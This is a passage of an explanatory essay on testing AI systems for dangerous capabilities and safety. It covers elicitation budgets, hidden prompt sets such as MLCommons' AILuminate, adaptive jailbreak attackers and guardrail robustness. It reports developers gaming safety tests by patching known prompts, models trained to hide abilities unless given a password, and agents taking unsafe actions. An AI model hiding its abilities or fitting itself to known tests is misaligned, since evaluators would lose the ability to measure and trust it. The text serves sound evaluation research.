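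Suppose the harness builders had practised on public tasks of similar difficulty, and the new model solved 80 per cent of those. The company should still compare the 61 per cent with its threshold, since some of the extra 19 points probably come from the builders' familiarity with the public tasks. METR treats a gap like this as a warning sign. It recommends also testing a less tuned agent, because a harness that fits the practice tasks too closely can lower the score on new ones and hide a danger.

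An elicited score below the threshold is harder to interpret. Say the new model had solved 43 per cent of the tasks with 25 million tokens each and 46 per cent with 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the limit with

*g* = (*y*(limit) − *y*(limit / 2)) / log₁₀ 2

where *y* is the score at a given budget. Here *g* = 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. If the score kept rising at that rate, the model would reach 50 per cent with about 2.5 times the budget, or 125 million tokens per task. A well-funded attacker could pay for that, so 46 per cent would be little comfort. If *g* were only 1, the model would need ten thousand times the budget.

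### Patching a model against known prompts

Another type of test checks whether a model behaves safely, for example by refusing to help with a crime. Developers can do the equivalent of hardcoding on these tests by training the model to refuse known test prompts or by adding a filter that blocks them. The model may then be just as likely to answer the same requests when they are worded differently.

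Such a test therefore needs secrecy, as a contest does, so that developers can't prepare for the exact prompts. It also needs strong attackers, as a test for dangerous capabilities does, because a model can look safe when nobody has tried hard to make it misbehave.

MLCommons, a non-profit that runs industry benchmarks, uses a hidden set of prompts to try to prevent patching. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark of 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool. Developers can practise on one set, a tenth of which is public. MLCommons keeps the other secret and uses it for the official grade. It also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to look for signs of overfitting.

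Several language models grade the answers together. MLCommons also keeps the details of this grading system secret, because a developer with a copy could use it to block every answer it would mark down and get a perfect score for a system that was not perfectly safe.

The rules discourage any technique that raises the score without making the system correspondingly safer. For instance, developers may not study the topics in each category and tune a system to refuse questions about them. If they advertise a result, the system on sale must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Violations can lead to a permanent ban.

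Because the two sets come from one pool, comparing them is a good test for memorised prompts. If a system gives unsafe answers to 2 per cent of each set, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.18 percentage points, so a gap of 0.5 points would be suspicious. The gap due to chance would in practice be somewhat wider, because suppliers wrote some prompts as variations on others.

The shared pool also makes the hidden prompts very similar in style to the practice ones, so a developer who trains a model on the practice set may improve its official grade without making it much safer against requests written in other ways. ARC's organisers had the same problem with puzzles that closely resembled each other.

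The attackers in AILuminate are also fairly weak. Its prompts imitate naive users and users with a basic understanding of AI safety, and each conversation consists of one prompt and one answer. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get unsafe answers substantially more often. In a side study, the company PRISM Eval automatically improved its prompts based on their results, and their success rate rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. A system could earn the top grade, Excellent, which allows about 12 unsafe answers to 12,000 prompts, and still be easy for an adaptive attacker to break.

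Guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot, provide some evidence on the gap between known and unseen prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The model with the best overall accuracy fell from 91.0 per cent on the public prompts to 33.8 per cent on the new ones, while another lost only 6.5 points.

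The first model may have done better on the public prompts without having trained on them, because the two sets differed in other ways. The new prompts were designed to be subtler. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless requests that a guardrail should let through, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets most things through would therefore do better on the public set even if it had never seen it. A cleaner test would be to compare results on the public prompts with results on reworded versions that keep the same meaning and difficulty.

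The harness can also change how safely an agent behaves. In *ClawsBench*, written skills helped agents finish more tasks but also increased their rate of unsafe actions, and adding a general prompt brought the rate back down. With both the skills and the prompt, Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks (63 per cent) but tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions (23 per cent), while GPT-5.4's rate was 7 per cent. A model's safety score in one set-up may therefore not apply in another.

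### Objections to strong elicitation and secret tests

Strong elicitation takes a lot of compute and labor. In AISI's suite of 71 short hacking tasks, each model attempts every task five times. With a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, one model could use up to 17.75 billion tokens, compared with 0.89 billion at a limit of 2.5 million. The testers also have to build and debug the harness.

They do not need such a large budget for every model, though. If a model crosses the danger threshold with a minimal harness, more elicitation is unnecessary. Only models that score below the threshold need it, and those far below need less than those just under. AISI is also developing ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs, and to find the smallest budget beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks.

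Another objection is that elicitation has no natural end. Someone may always find a better prompt, and *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release. METR's guidelines, however, give testers a stopping point. On the development set, testers must first fix all spurious failures. They must then either deal with every major type of failure or fix the five most important and find that new types keep appearing. Afterwards, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to find one.

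Testers can also check their methods on a model whose hidden ability they already know about. *The Elicitation Game* does this with models trained to reveal an ability only when the prompt contains a password. A method that fails to bring out the ability without the password would be a poor basis for calling another model safe. Success offers only limited reassurance, because an ability researchers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one nobody suspects. Companies therefore need a safety margin below the threshold, and they have reason to test again as tokens get cheaper.

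Elicitation also makes models harder to compare. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that testers who optimise the harness separately for each model are comparing whole agents, and that a fair comparison of the models requires a shared harness. Testers can do both kinds of evaluation. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI tracks progress with a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, though it knows that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for its simulated network attacks.

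A low token limit can also distort measurements of progress. Among models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at the same wide range of token budgets.

Secret tests also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the prompts are fair or whether the grader made mistakes. This is a serious problem for AILuminate, whose developers consider errors by their secret jury of models the largest source of uncertainty in its grades. Publishing the prompts and grader would let outsiders find such errors, but it would also let AI developers tune their systems to the test. Publishing tests for dangerous capabilities could also spread dangerous information contained in the tasks.

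Organisers can publish a sample and give trusted outsiders access to the rest. A testing organisation could also publish harmless prompts after retiring them, with the model's answers and the grader's verdicts. Outsiders could then check the old grades, but would still have to trust the current ones. To protect independent testers' secrecy, the EU Code forbids companies to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of those testers' tests without permission.
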